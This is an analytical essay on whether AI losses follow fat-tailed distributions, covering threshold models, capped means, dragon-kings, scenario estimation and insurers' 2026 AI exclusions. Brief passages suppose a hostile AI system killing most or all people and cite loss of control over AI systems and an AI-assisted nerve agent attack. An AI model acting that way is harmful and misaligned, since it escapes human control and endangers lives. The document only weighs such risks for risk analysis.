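*Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that security researchers have so far found most of the widely shared flaws in AI software before anyone exploited them at scale. Its example is a flaw that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce and could have exposed customer data. Flaws that criminals found and kept secret would be missing from the paper's count.

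### Perrier's threshold model

Some people expect the largest AI losses to come from a sudden shift in how a system behaves. Perrier tries to derive a fat tail from such a shift. In this model, a control parameter varies at random. Perrier does not specify the parameter, which could be the computing power behind a system or the intensity of attacks on it. When the parameter is below a critical value, the system is safe and the loss is zero. Above that value, the system moves to a dangerous state, and the loss depends on how far it moves.

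Let d be the amount by which the parameter exceeds the critical value. Perrier's theorem assumes that the response grows without limit as d approaches zero. If the loss is proportional to d^(−k), and d is about equally likely to take any value near zero, then α = 1/k, as for other losses that grow without limit near a threshold. But then a system just past the critical value does more harm than one far beyond it, which is hard to believe if the parameter is computing power or the intensity of attacks.

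Perrier's worked example behaves differently. It describes the system with the function

V(x) = x³ − ax

where x is the system's state, a is the control parameter and the critical value of a is zero. The system settles where V has a minimum, which is at x = √(a/3). The response therefore starts at zero and rises with the square root of d, without any jump. When a is negative, V has no minimum at all, so the example also lacks the safe state that should exist below the critical value.

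If the loss equals the response raised to the power p, it is proportional to d^(p/2). The loss then exceeds x only when d exceeds a constant multiple of x^(2/p), so the tail of the losses depends on the tail of d. The table shows the result for the two loss functions that Perrier suggests.

| Distribution of d | Loss proportional to the response | Loss proportional to its square |
|---|---|---|
| Has an upper limit | Capped | Capped |
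| Exponential | Thinner than exponential | Exponential |
| Power law with exponent 1.5 | Fat, α = 3 | Fat, α = 1.5 |

In the example, losses are fat-tailed only if the control parameter already is. Perrier partly acknowledges this, noting that losses inherit a generalized Pareto tail if the parameter can grow without limit and has a suitable distribution. The model gives no reason to expect such a distribution in AI systems.

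Even a sudden shift wouldn't guarantee a power law. If crossing the critical value always moved the system by about the same amount, the large losses would all be similar in size and form a group separate from the smaller ones. Perrier advises finding such parameters and keeping them away from their critical values. That is sensible in either version, but in the square-root version a small overshoot causes only a small loss, which gives some warning.

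### Harms that look thin-tailed

Many AI errors affect only one person or transaction, which limits the loss. That limit can disappear if a shared fault causes the same error in many cases.

| Harm | What limits a single loss | What could remove the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a refund policy | The price of one customer's ticket | It tells every customer the same thing |
| An agent makes a wrong payment | Its spending limit | A faulty update affects thousands of agents |
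| A system misreads a medical scan | One patient is at risk | Every hospital with that system makes the same error |
| A self-driving car crashes | The number of people in or near the car | A whole fleet receives the same faulty software |

The losses in the first column should have a thin tail as long as the errors are independent. A company can test for independence by counting the errors each day. If independent errors average 1,000 a day, the daily count should have a standard deviation of only about 32. A day with 1,500 errors would be almost impossible unless the errors had a common cause or people had used the system much more. The test doesn't require loss figures, so a company could run it long before it had enough large losses to estimate the tail.

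### Extreme events or correctable harm

Some researchers expect rare, extreme events to account for most of the harm from AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) complained in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that the field lacked a systematic discussion of how to manage long-tail risks. Hendrycks writes in a textbook chapter, *Safety Engineering*, that any competent risk management must consider unlikely events with a high impact. This is a good argument for preparing for such events, but not an estimate of how likely they are.

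*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt 2024) gives three reasons why extreme events might happen. New abilities can appear without warning when developers build larger models. More capable models aren't necessarily more trustworthy, but people use them for increasingly important tasks. Developers also have little incentive to prevent harm that is spread across society, because they don't pay for it. Kolt cites a drug discovery system that researchers repurposed to design chemical weapons. In less than six hours, it designed the nerve agent VX and many other known agents.

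Kolt borrows the term "black swan" from Taleb, who uses it for an extreme event that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to. This differs from a fat tail, because an unexpected disaster need not come from a power-law distribution, and experts may fully expect a fat-tailed event. Kolt lists COVID-19 as a black swan but also cites an article about Taleb's objection to calling it one. Since past data can't point to a true black swan, a mild record of AI incidents can't support Kolt's view or count for much against it.

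Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that harm from AI will mostly be gradual and correctable. They expect AI to spread only as fast as people and institutions can adapt, and especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to learn from small failures. They also argue that the best defences against misuse often lie outside the model. For example, email filters can stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

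Gradual progress in AI doesn't determine how losses are distributed. Hanson has long argued that AI will advance through many small innovations spread across many firms, so no single system should suddenly pull far ahead. But weapons have also mostly improved step by step, and in his work on wars he predicts that the largest events cause most of the expected harm.

OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update about a week after releasing it, which supports the view that people can correct AI harm. The claim that adoption is slow is harder to defend in general, because *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that buying a coding assistant is very different from letting AI run a power grid.

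*What's Hard About Long Tails?* raises a stronger objection. In its example, a fire insurer that prevents the more common kinds of fire also removes the frequent losses that would have served as warnings of the rare disasters. This argument depends on large losses having different causes from small ones. A spending limit that a company introduces after a $10,000 mistake also prevents a $10 million one, but it doesn't prevent the theft of a database.

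The two views differ on how often large losses become much larger. If people respond more strongly as harm grows, few events that pass $10 million should go on to pass $100 million. Under a power law with α = 1, one in ten should. If 30 separate events passed $10 million and none passed $100 million, that would be good evidence against an α of 1 or less, because the chance of that result would then be at most 4%. It would be weak evidence against an α of 1.5, which gives a 38% chance of the same result. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 94 events, none of them passing $100 million.

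Knowing what caused the largest losses would also help decide between the views. If most had the same causes as earlier, smaller incidents, fixing small failures promptly would prevent much of the harm. The comparison with the fire insurer would fit better if most of the largest losses were of a new kind.

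## Estimating losses larger than any on record

Both the average AI loss and the chance of a catastrophe depend heavily on losses that have not happened yet. An analyst has to extend a curve past the largest recorded loss or use judgement in place of the missing data. Either way, the assumptions can affect the estimate more than the recorded losses do.

### The mean depends on the cap

Every real loss has a limit, so no true mean is infinite. If losses follow a power law above a minimum u and cannot exceed a cap H, their mean is

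α/(1 − α) · (H^(1−α) − u^(1−α)) / (u^(−α) − H^(−α))

The table applies this to losses of at least $1 million. The middle exponent, 0.74, is Henderson and colleagues' estimate for common-cause cyber events.

| Cap | Mean if α = 0.5 | Mean if α = 0.74 | Mean if α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $316 million | $54 million | $5.4 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100 million | $5.6 million |
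| $10 trillion | $3.2 billion | $185 million | $5.8 million |

The cap matters little when α is well above 1, because losses near the cap are too rare to add much to the mean. When α is below 1, the mean keeps growing as the cap rises. With α at 0.74 and a cap of $10 trillion, almost half of the mean comes from losses above $1 trillion. Only about one loss in 34,000 is that large, so no record of AI losses could confirm such a mean.

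The average of the largest losses, which *Infinite-mean models in risk management* calls expected shortfall, depends on the cap too. With α at 0.74, the worst 1% of losses average about $4.3 billion with the lowest cap in the table and $17 billion with the highest.

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) analyse 174 nuclear accidents and estimate α at about 0.55 for the cost of those since 1980. They put the average damage at about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and at $5.5 billion if the limit is ten times higher. The data don't support one limit over the other, because the losses show no sign of bunching at a maximum.

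### Using a known bound

Some losses have a known bound. A disease can't kill more people than are alive, and a reinsurance contract usually states the most it will pay. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, present a way to use such a bound without cutting the curve off abruptly. The analyst replaces each loss y with

z = L − H · ln((H − y)/(H − L))

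where L is the smallest possible loss and H the bound. Losses far below the bound hardly change, but a loss of half the bound becomes about 0.69H, and one at 99% of the bound becomes 4.6H. Since z has no upper limit, the analyst can fit an ordinary power-law tail to it, even one with α below 1. Converting the fitted curve back to the original scale gives a finite mean. Taleb and Cirillo call this the "shadow mean", because it is not visible in the data. In their work on epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb used the method with world population as the bound.

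There are two simpler ways to impose a cap. Truncation, which the first table used, removes all losses above the cap and spreads their probability over the smaller ones. An analyst can also keep that probability and count every larger loss as equal to the cap. With α at 0.74 and a minimum of $1 million, the three methods give these means:

| Method | Cap of $100 billion | Cap of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
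| Truncation | $54 million | $185 million |
| Taleb and Cirillo's transformation | $67 million | $227 million |
| Larger losses count as equal to the cap | $74 million | $251 million |

For the same α below 1, truncation gives a lower mean than Taleb and Cirillo's method, although they write that it gives a higher one. The choice of method changes the mean by about a third, while the choice of cap more than triples it.

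Researchers can't use the losses on record to correct a wrong guess about the bound H. A loss of $100 million becomes $100.05 million if H is $100 billion, and barely changes at all if H is $10 trillion. The fitted tail is therefore almost the same in both cases, although the means are very different. This is a serious problem for AI losses measured in money, because a firm can lose only what it owns but can do far more harm than that to customers and strangers. Estimating the bound from past losses is no safer. In 2015, researchers estimated a maximum size for data breaches that a breach at Yahoo had already exceeded.

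### From past disasters to extinction

Deaths can't exceed the world's population, but a modeler still has to specify what happens near that limit. Hanson starts from a power law for war deaths with an α of 0.41 and assumes that humanity needs at least 100 survivors to recover. In his simplest version, a disaster kills everyone if the power law gives it a severity greater than the world's population. The chance of this is roughly 1 in 1,000 a year.

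In the other version, the number of deaths D depends on the severity S and the population T:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

A disaster with S equal to T then kills half of humanity. S would have to be about 67 million times T to leave only 100 survivors out of the 6.7 billion people alive when Hanson wrote. This version assumes people differ widely in their ability to survive, for example because some live in remote places or have stockpiles. Hanson puts the yearly chance of fewer than 100 survivors at 1 in 500,000.

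The next table compares both versions with the other ways of imposing a cap. It starts from exactly 1 in 1,000, so its figure for Hanson's gradual version differs from his rounded one.

| Rule near the bound | Yearly chance that fewer than 100 people survive |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies once severity exceeds the population | 1 in 1,000 |
| Taleb and Cirillo's transformation | 1 in 3,300 |
| Hanson's gradual version | 1 in 1.6 million |
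| Truncation at the population | 1 in 160 billion |

All four rules give similar chances for wars of the size on record, so past deaths can't show which is right.

A disaster can't kill more people than are alive, so the real tail must fall faster than a power law near that limit. With 8 billion people alive, a plain power law makes a disaster that has killed 4 billion as likely to double as one that has killed 2 billion. It makes one that has killed 8 billion just as likely to double again, which is impossible. A power law that ignores the limit will therefore tend to overstate the chance of extinction, but the existence of a limit isn't enough to determine by how much. In the table, making the tail fall faster near the limit lowers the chance by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 160 million.

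The exponent is uncertain too. If α is 0.41, a war that kills everyone is 6.6 times rarer than one that kills at least 1% of humanity. If α is 0.7, as Clauset and colleagues found for the intensity of wars, it is 25 times rarer. Hanson warns that these exponents are reliable only within the range of the data and treats the power law as a reference case.

AI has no record of mass-casualty events to extrapolate from, and borrowing an exponent from other disasters can conflict with what people believe about AI. Under a power law with α = 1.5, someone who puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at 5% should also expect an average of 1.6 AI disasters in that decade that kill at least a tenth of humanity. Anyone who rejects that has to lower the 5% or give up the power law. One reason to give it up is that a hostile AI system able to kill most people might well be able to kill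 the rest, in which case the worst outcomes would cluster at the upper bound, where everyone dies.

### Losses beyond the power law

*Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) argues that the largest events in many systems exceed what the power law for smaller events predicts. Sornette calls these events dragon-kings. When a material breaks under stress, the small cracks follow a power law, but the final rupture releases many times more energy than the largest of them. He attributes dragon-kings to feedback that amplifies some events far more than others.

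Dividing an event into parts can hide a dragon-king. Sornette notes that the Nasdaq stock index falls by 10% on about one trading day in 1,000. If each day's fall were independent of the others, three such falls in a row would happen about once in 4 million years. But markets around the world have had many crashes that large in recent decades, because losses on successive days temporarily become dependent.

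The nuclear record contains a possible example. Wheatley and colleagues examined the 15 largest radiation releases with usable measurements. Eleven were consistent with a power law, but the other four (Kyshtym, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) were each at least 100 times larger than any of those. A model that put the largest releases in a separate group fitted significantly better (p = 0.04). The evidence for a separate group is weaker in financial damage (p of about 0.1), partly because the huge releases were not all equally costly. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon-kings, though it notes that the shape of the tail weakens its tests.

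Whether an event counts as a dragon-king also depends on the curve fitted to the losses. In *Black swans or dragon kings?*, Janczura and Weron (2011) studied US catastrophe losses from 1990 to 2004. An earlier study had fitted a Pareto distribution to all losses from the 1990s, and the two largest, Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake, looked like outliers. When Janczura and Weron fitted a power law only to the tail, α was 0.97 and neither event was unusual. An apparent dragon-king may therefore just mean that the analyst fitted the wrong curve to the smaller losses.

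The best reason to expect dragon-kings among AI losses is that most firms depend on a few providers, so one fault could affect many firms at once. Allowing for dragon-kings can change an estimate greatly. In the nuclear study, the yearly damage with a 1% chance of being exceeded ranges from $54 billion to $332 billion, depending on the assumed accident rate and on whether the model gives the largest accidents a fatter tail.

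### When the future differs from the record

These extrapolations assume that future losses come from the same distribution as past ones. The nuclear record suggests that this assumption can fail badly. Among accidents costing more than $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail became fatter. Before 1980 it fell exponentially, and afterwards it followed the power law with α at about 0.55.

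Fukushima cost about $166 billion. An accident that costly has a 1 in 10¹⁹⁰ chance under an exponential distribution with the earlier median, and about a 1 in 140 chance under the later power law. So an analyst in 1979 could reasonably have called nuclear losses thin-tailed.

Wheatley and colleagues suggest that safety measures introduced after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident suppressed moderate accidents but not extreme ones. Better reporting of small accidents may also explain part of the fall in the median. Because the researchers noticed the change in the data before testing for it, their p-value of 0.015 makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

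AI systems change much faster than reactors, so an exponent fitted to losses from chatbots that answer questions is a poor guide to losses from agents that move money. If a new generation of systems lowered α from 1.5 to 1.2, a loss 10,000 times the threshold would become 16 times as likely. With 50 losses from each generation, the sampling error would be almost as large as the change, so we probably couldn't detect it from the record.

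Even if nothing changes, uncertainty about the parameters can make a forecast fat-tailed when the process is thin-tailed. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution, and ten of them average $1 million. If the analyst knew that the true mean was $1 million, the chance of a loss above $20 million would be 1 in 485 million. But other means could also have produced those ten losses. Averaging over them, with a standard prior for an unknown scale, gives

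S(x) = (1 + x/10)^(−10)

with x in millions of dollars. The chance of a loss above $20 million is now 1 in 59,000. The forecast has a power-law tail, with an exponent equal to the number of losses. The economist Martin Weitzman used similar reasoning to argue that limited knowledge of how the climate responds makes forecasts of climate damage fat-tailed.

This effect shrinks quickly as data accumulate. With 100 losses, the exponent is 100, and the chance of a loss above $20 million is 1 in 83 million. Uncertainty about the mean alone therefore can't produce an α near 1 unless there are almost no data. Doubt about whether the exponential is the right distribution is harder to remove.

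Taleb makes a broader argument in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (2012). A probability can't be negative, so when an estimate is tiny, the true probability can be far above it but only slightly below it. Suppose a model gives an event a chance of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the correct figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000. *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) adds errors in the estimated errors and concludes that forecasters should treat the future as more fat-tailed than the past. This advice is sensible, but how much fatter they should make the tail depends on the errors they assume.

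Uncertain growth has an especially strong effect. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) considers a quantity that grows exponentially at an unknown rate. If the rate itself follows an exponential distribution with mean m, the quantity after t years has a power-law tail with

α = 1/(mt)

With an average growth rate of 20% a year, α is 1 after five years and 0.5 after ten. The forecast's tail gets fatter with time even though growth is steady. But this result requires growth rates to have no upper limit, and a normally distributed rate would give a lognormal distribution instead.

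### Writing scenarios for missing disasters

Carpenter and colleagues propose replacing some of the missing data with scenarios. One group writes a detailed account of a disaster, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often it would happen and what it would cost. Multiplying the two estimates gives the expected loss from that scenario, and adding up the expected losses from all the scenarios gives a total. The US Treasury already runs a similar exercise for terrorism, in which insurers estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues sketch a nerve agent attack on the New York subway by someone who had help from an AI model.

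The method at least includes disasters that have not happened, whereas an estimate based only on past losses implicitly sets their cost at zero. Keeping the two groups separate also lets underwriters assign a low probability to a vivid story.

But the total depends on frequencies that nobody can check. A $100 billion disaster adds $1 billion a year if underwriters expect it once a century, and $10 million if they expect it once in 10,000 years. A bomb on a particular street corner on a particular date is almost certain not to happen, so the scenario has to represent a wider class of attacks. The estimate depends on how wide the underwriters make that class, and they count some losses twice if classes overlap. The model also assumes that the mean loss is finite, so it can't help to test that assumption.

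The nuclear industry's standard method for estimating risk assigns probabilities and damage to a list of failure scenarios. According to Wheatley and colleagues, studies of actual accidents have almost always found that this method greatly underestimates the risk. Its defenders reply that many of the risk analyses covered only normal operation or failures that begin inside the plant. That defends the calculations, but it also means that the lists left out important scenarios. Lists of AI failures would be at least as likely to do so.

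### Borrowing a distribution

Perrier's *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* describes an invented warehouse that shows how much a borrowed distribution depends on the extreme failures added to it. Picking an order takes an average of 10 units of time without AI. With AI-driven robots it normally takes 8, but in 2% of cases the time is drawn from a Pareto distribution whose exponent the paper does not specify.

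Suppose that an extreme failure takes at least 20 units and has a chance of ε. The average time with AI is then

8(1 − ε) + ε · 20α/(α − 1)

when α is above 1.

| α of extreme failures | ε = 1% | ε = 2% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 10.6 |
| 1.2 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| 1.1 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 18.6 |
| 1 or less | infinite | infinite | infinite |

With Perrier's 2%, the robots are faster on average than the old system if α is above about 1.23, and slower if it is below. The chance that an order takes more than 1,000 units varies far more with α than the average does, from 1 in 6 million at α = 3 to 1 in 3,700 at α = 1.1. Estimating α precisely would take many orders. A thousand orders would include about 20 extreme failures, and if the estimate of α from those were 1.2, its 95% range would be about 0.7 to 1.7.

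The result also depends on how a model connects the stages. Perrier simulated the process from forecasting demand to delivery in two ways. In one simulation, correlations linked the stages, and full use of AI lowered the total that one run in 20 exceeds from 43 to 31. In the other, the process moved between working and failed states, and AI raised that figure from 91 to 167.

When real data are scarce, Perrier suggests asking a language model to invent outcomes and fitting the distribution to them. But the sample prompt states that the AI forecaster "occasionally produces large outliers", so a fat tail in the invented outcomes would not be evidence of a fat tail in real ones.

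A limit the company can enforce is more useful here than a better guess at α. If staff take over any order that reaches 200 units and finish it at once, the average time with ε at 2% is between 8.4 and 10.0 for every α from 0.5 to 3. The robots are then no slower on average than the old system, even at values of α that would otherwise make the mean infinite.

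## What insurers' exclusions do and do not show

Insurers lose money if they misjudge a tail, so their coverage decisions are evidence of what they believe about it. In 2026 many of them began excluding AI losses from ordinary policies. We would expect this if they thought the losses were fat-tailed, but insurers also exclude risks for reasons unrelated to the tail.

### What insurers cover in late 2026

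*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent coverage", meaning it came from policies that never mention AI. For example, if a company's chatbot gives harmful advice, the company's professional or general liability insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced.

Insurers are responding with exclusions, clauses that remove a kind of loss from a policy. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, filed clauses effective January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own versions, and US regulators had approved over 80% of such forms by the time of the report. In September the market was still split and had no clear standard, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against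 assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

A few specialist insurers sell cover for AI losses, either as an addition to an existing policy or as a separate one. The separate policies cover losses from causes such as false statements by a model, leaked data and copyright infringement. They pay up to $50 million, which, according to the report, is 10 to 100 times too low for the largest corporate users. Insurers also exclude large outages at the companies that supply the models.

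Several firms in the industry have warned about such common-cause events. In November the insurance broker Aon said that failures at major technology providers could expose insurers to systemic losses (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). In *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, says the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for model providers. Kalinich also co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so the two sources aren't independent.

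The insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen found that losses can spread even between clients with different AI providers (Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*), because systems that look independent may share hidden weaknesses (Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). If so, excluding outages at a single provider removes only part of the risk.

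### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. In the filing, it warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also says its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026) and lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the possible outcomes (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

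This filing is weak evidence about the tail. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, so they have good reason to include remote ones. The filing says a loss could be too large to insure but gives no probability, and such a loss is possible under either kind of tail. A lack of "expertise" is also a different problem from a lack of "capacity", and may only mean that the industry has not yet learned to price AI.

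The filing's most concrete information is about a past loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The settlement was 30 times the highest limit on the separate AI policies, but it came from a legal dispute, not a malfunction. Anthropic has also promised to compensate others without an upper limit, through uncapped indemnities, so it could have to cover other companies' losses.

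### When sharing losses makes things worse

If α is below 1, a bank with two business lines needs more than twice the capital of a bank with one. Insurers that share losses have the same problem.

Suppose two insurers each face one loss of at least $1 million, and each can pay up to $100 million. The losses are independent and follow a Pareto distribution. The insurers can each keep their own loss or agree to split the total equally. If they split it, both fail when the total exceeds $200 million.

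| α | Chance that an insurer fails if it keeps its own loss | Chance if it pays half of both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 14.1% |
| 1 | 1% | 1.03% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A total above $200 million usually comes from one loss of about that size. A loss above $200 million is 2^α times less likely than one above $100 million, but either of the two losses could be the large one. Sharing therefore multiplies the chance of failure by roughly 2/2^α, or 2^(1−α), which is above 1 when α is below 1. When α is exactly 1, this factor is 1, but sharing still raises the chance of failure slightly because two fairly large losses can add up to more than $200 million.

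*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) builds on a general version of this result. For independent Pareto losses with α of 1 or less, spreading a portfolio over several losses makes it more likely that the total exceeds any given level above the minimum loss. An insurer is therefore less likely to fail if it holds one whole loss than if it holds pieces of many.

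If the mean loss is finite, sharing can raise the chance of exceeding some levels only if it lowers the chance of exceeding others. The mean of a positive loss equals the area under its survival function, which gives the chance of exceeding each level, and sharing leaves the mean unchanged. An infinite mean removes this constraint.

A cap makes the mean finite, but it helps only if it is low enough. In the example with α at 0.5, if each policy has a limit of $150 million, one loss can no longer make both insurers fail, and sharing cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 1.7%. With a limit of $200 million or more, the chance under sharing is 14.1%, the same as without a limit. Chen and colleagues also find that not sharing is still preferred under a cap if the cap is high enough.

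*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that diversification breaks down when a single loss can dwarf all the others. This is true of uncapped losses, but it is much less of a problem under today's policy limits. If α is 0.5 and the limit is $50 million, the average payment is about $13 million, even though the mean loss is infinite. One hundred independent claims would cost about $1.3 billion, with a standard deviation of only about $170 million. But if one fault caused all 100 claims and each reached the limit, the insurer would owe $5 billion at once.

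The result that Chen and colleagues use also raises a problem for the report's proposal that AI developers cover each other's catastrophic losses through a mutual insurer. If α is 1 or less and members share losses without a limit, joining makes a very large bill more likely for each of them. The mutual could avoid this by capping what each member pays, and it might also reduce losses by enforcing safety standards. Chen and colleagues find that passing such losses to outsiders who tolerate more risk can benefit both sides. This finding supports the report's proposal for government cover more than its proposal for a mutual.

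### Five reasons for an exclusion

An insurer might exclude AI because it expects a fat tail or many claims at once. It might also have too little data to set a price, be unsure who is legally liable, or want to avoid arguing over policies written before anyone considered AI. These reasons predict different behaviour:

| Reason | Limits | Prices | What insurers exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat tail | Low on each policy | Extra cover stays expensive even at high limits | Only the part of a loss above the limit |
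| Correlated claims | Low in total across all policies | Higher for clients who depend on a widely used provider | Failures at shared providers |
| Too little data | Low at first, then rising with experience | High, and very different from one insurer to another | New uses of AI, even where losses would be small |
| Unclear liability | Lower where the law is unsettled | Change after important court rulings | Claims by other people, but not the client's own losses |
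| Avoiding disputes | About the same under a separate policy | About the same in total | AI losses under general policies only |

The exclusion of provider outages closely matches the prediction for correlated claims. It is good evidence that insurers worry about common-cause events, but it doesn't show that the sizes of such events follow a power law. It may not be independent evidence, because the report's own reason for concern is the three model providers' market share.

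The standard exclusion for general liability policies fits the fat-tail explanation less well. It defines generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create content such as text, images or code, so it excludes a chatbot's $500 mistake as well as a $5 billion disaster. A low coverage limit would have been enough to deal with the tail. Too little data, unclear liability or a wish to avoid disputes would better explain such a broad clause. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re, a large reinsurer, expects companies to buy back the cover that the exclusions remove, which also suggests that insurers are moving the risk to policies where they can price it.

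Legal uncertainty is also a plausible explanation for the exclusions. US consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, 140% more than in 2024. In the 1980s the US liability insurance market nearly collapsed, partly because courts changed the law in ways insurers had not predicted. A new ruling can also make many claims succeed at once, so unclear liability is hard to separate completely from correlated claims.

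Insurers cover other risks with very fat tails. Chen and colleagues cite Swiss solvency rules, which set a default α between 1 and 2 for most major damage losses and exactly 1 for some aircraft insurance. They also cite two Lloyd's of London syndicates whose large commercial property losses have an α considerably below 1. US insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, even though the costs of such accidents are among the most fat-tailed on record. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, they were already pricing that risk accurately in the 1970s with very little data. Insurers can therefore cover a risk despite a fat tail or a lack of data.

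The absence of an exclusion isn't evidence of a thin tail either. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers covered terrorism without pricing it properly. Afterwards they excluded it, then covered it again when the US government agreed to share the losses. Insurers may be making a similar mistake with AI. In one survey, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

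The exclusions can't be strong evidence for a fat tail if insurers would probably have written them anyway. For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that insurers would exclude AI if losses were fat-tailed, and a 70% chance if losses were thin-tailed, because their other reasons would still apply. Someone who initially thought a fat tail was 50% likely should then raise that to 56%. The 90% and 70% figures are guesses.

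Prices would be more informative. If independent losses follow a power law, the expected cost of raising a limit from $20 million to $40 million is 2^(1−α) times the cost of raising it from $10 million to $20 million. If r is the ratio of the two prices, then

α = 1 − log₂ r

Equal prices for the two increases imply an α of 1, and a second increase priced at half the first implies an α of 2. Under an exponential distribution with a mean of a few million dollars, the second increase would cost almost nothing. Nobody seems to have published such prices for AI policies. Insurers usually charge extra for the capital behind high limits, so an estimate of α based on these prices would tend to be too low.

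If insurers mainly lack data, exclusions should narrow and limits should rise as claims accumulate. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures that could help a US market for AI insurance develop. But higher limits wouldn't prove that the tail is thin, because a government guarantee would also encourage insurers to offer them.

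### Where the $50 billion line comes from

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that private insurers will offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion, such as outages like CrowdStrike's, and virtually none for larger ones, such as terrorism with AI-designed biological weapons or loss of control over AI systems.

The report calls the figure a "rule of thumb" and doesn't derive it. Elsewhere it says that losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and that the larger catastrophes would cost hundreds of billions or more. A threshold of $30 billion or $100 billion would fit those descriptions about as well.

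The report's historical examples don't determine the figure either. The report puts US losses from the CrowdStrike outage at tens of billions of dollars, far above other estimates of $5.4 billion and $1.7 billion. It puts the cost of the 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, but that includes lost economic output. The deaths and property damage alone come to $56 billion, only just above the threshold.

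It also matters whether the $50 billion is the total cost of a disaster or the part that insurers pay. Insurers have survived natural disasters with a much higher total cost, so $50 billion in total can't be a general limit on what they can withstand. For a nuclear accident in the US, insurers and the nuclear industry together pay up to about $13.5 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. For AI, insurers would have to pay out in full on 1,000 policies with today's highest limit to reach $50 billion.

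The $50 billion line is a reasonable guess about how much insurers will agree to pay, but it is not evidence of how often AI losses will exceed that amount. If losses follow a power law with tail exponent α from $1 million up, the part of each loss above $50 billion makes up 0.3% of the expected total when α is 1.5 and about 10% when α is 1.2. If α is 0.74 and no loss can exceed $1 trillion, that part makes up about 55%, so most of the expected cost would fall on governments or the victims.
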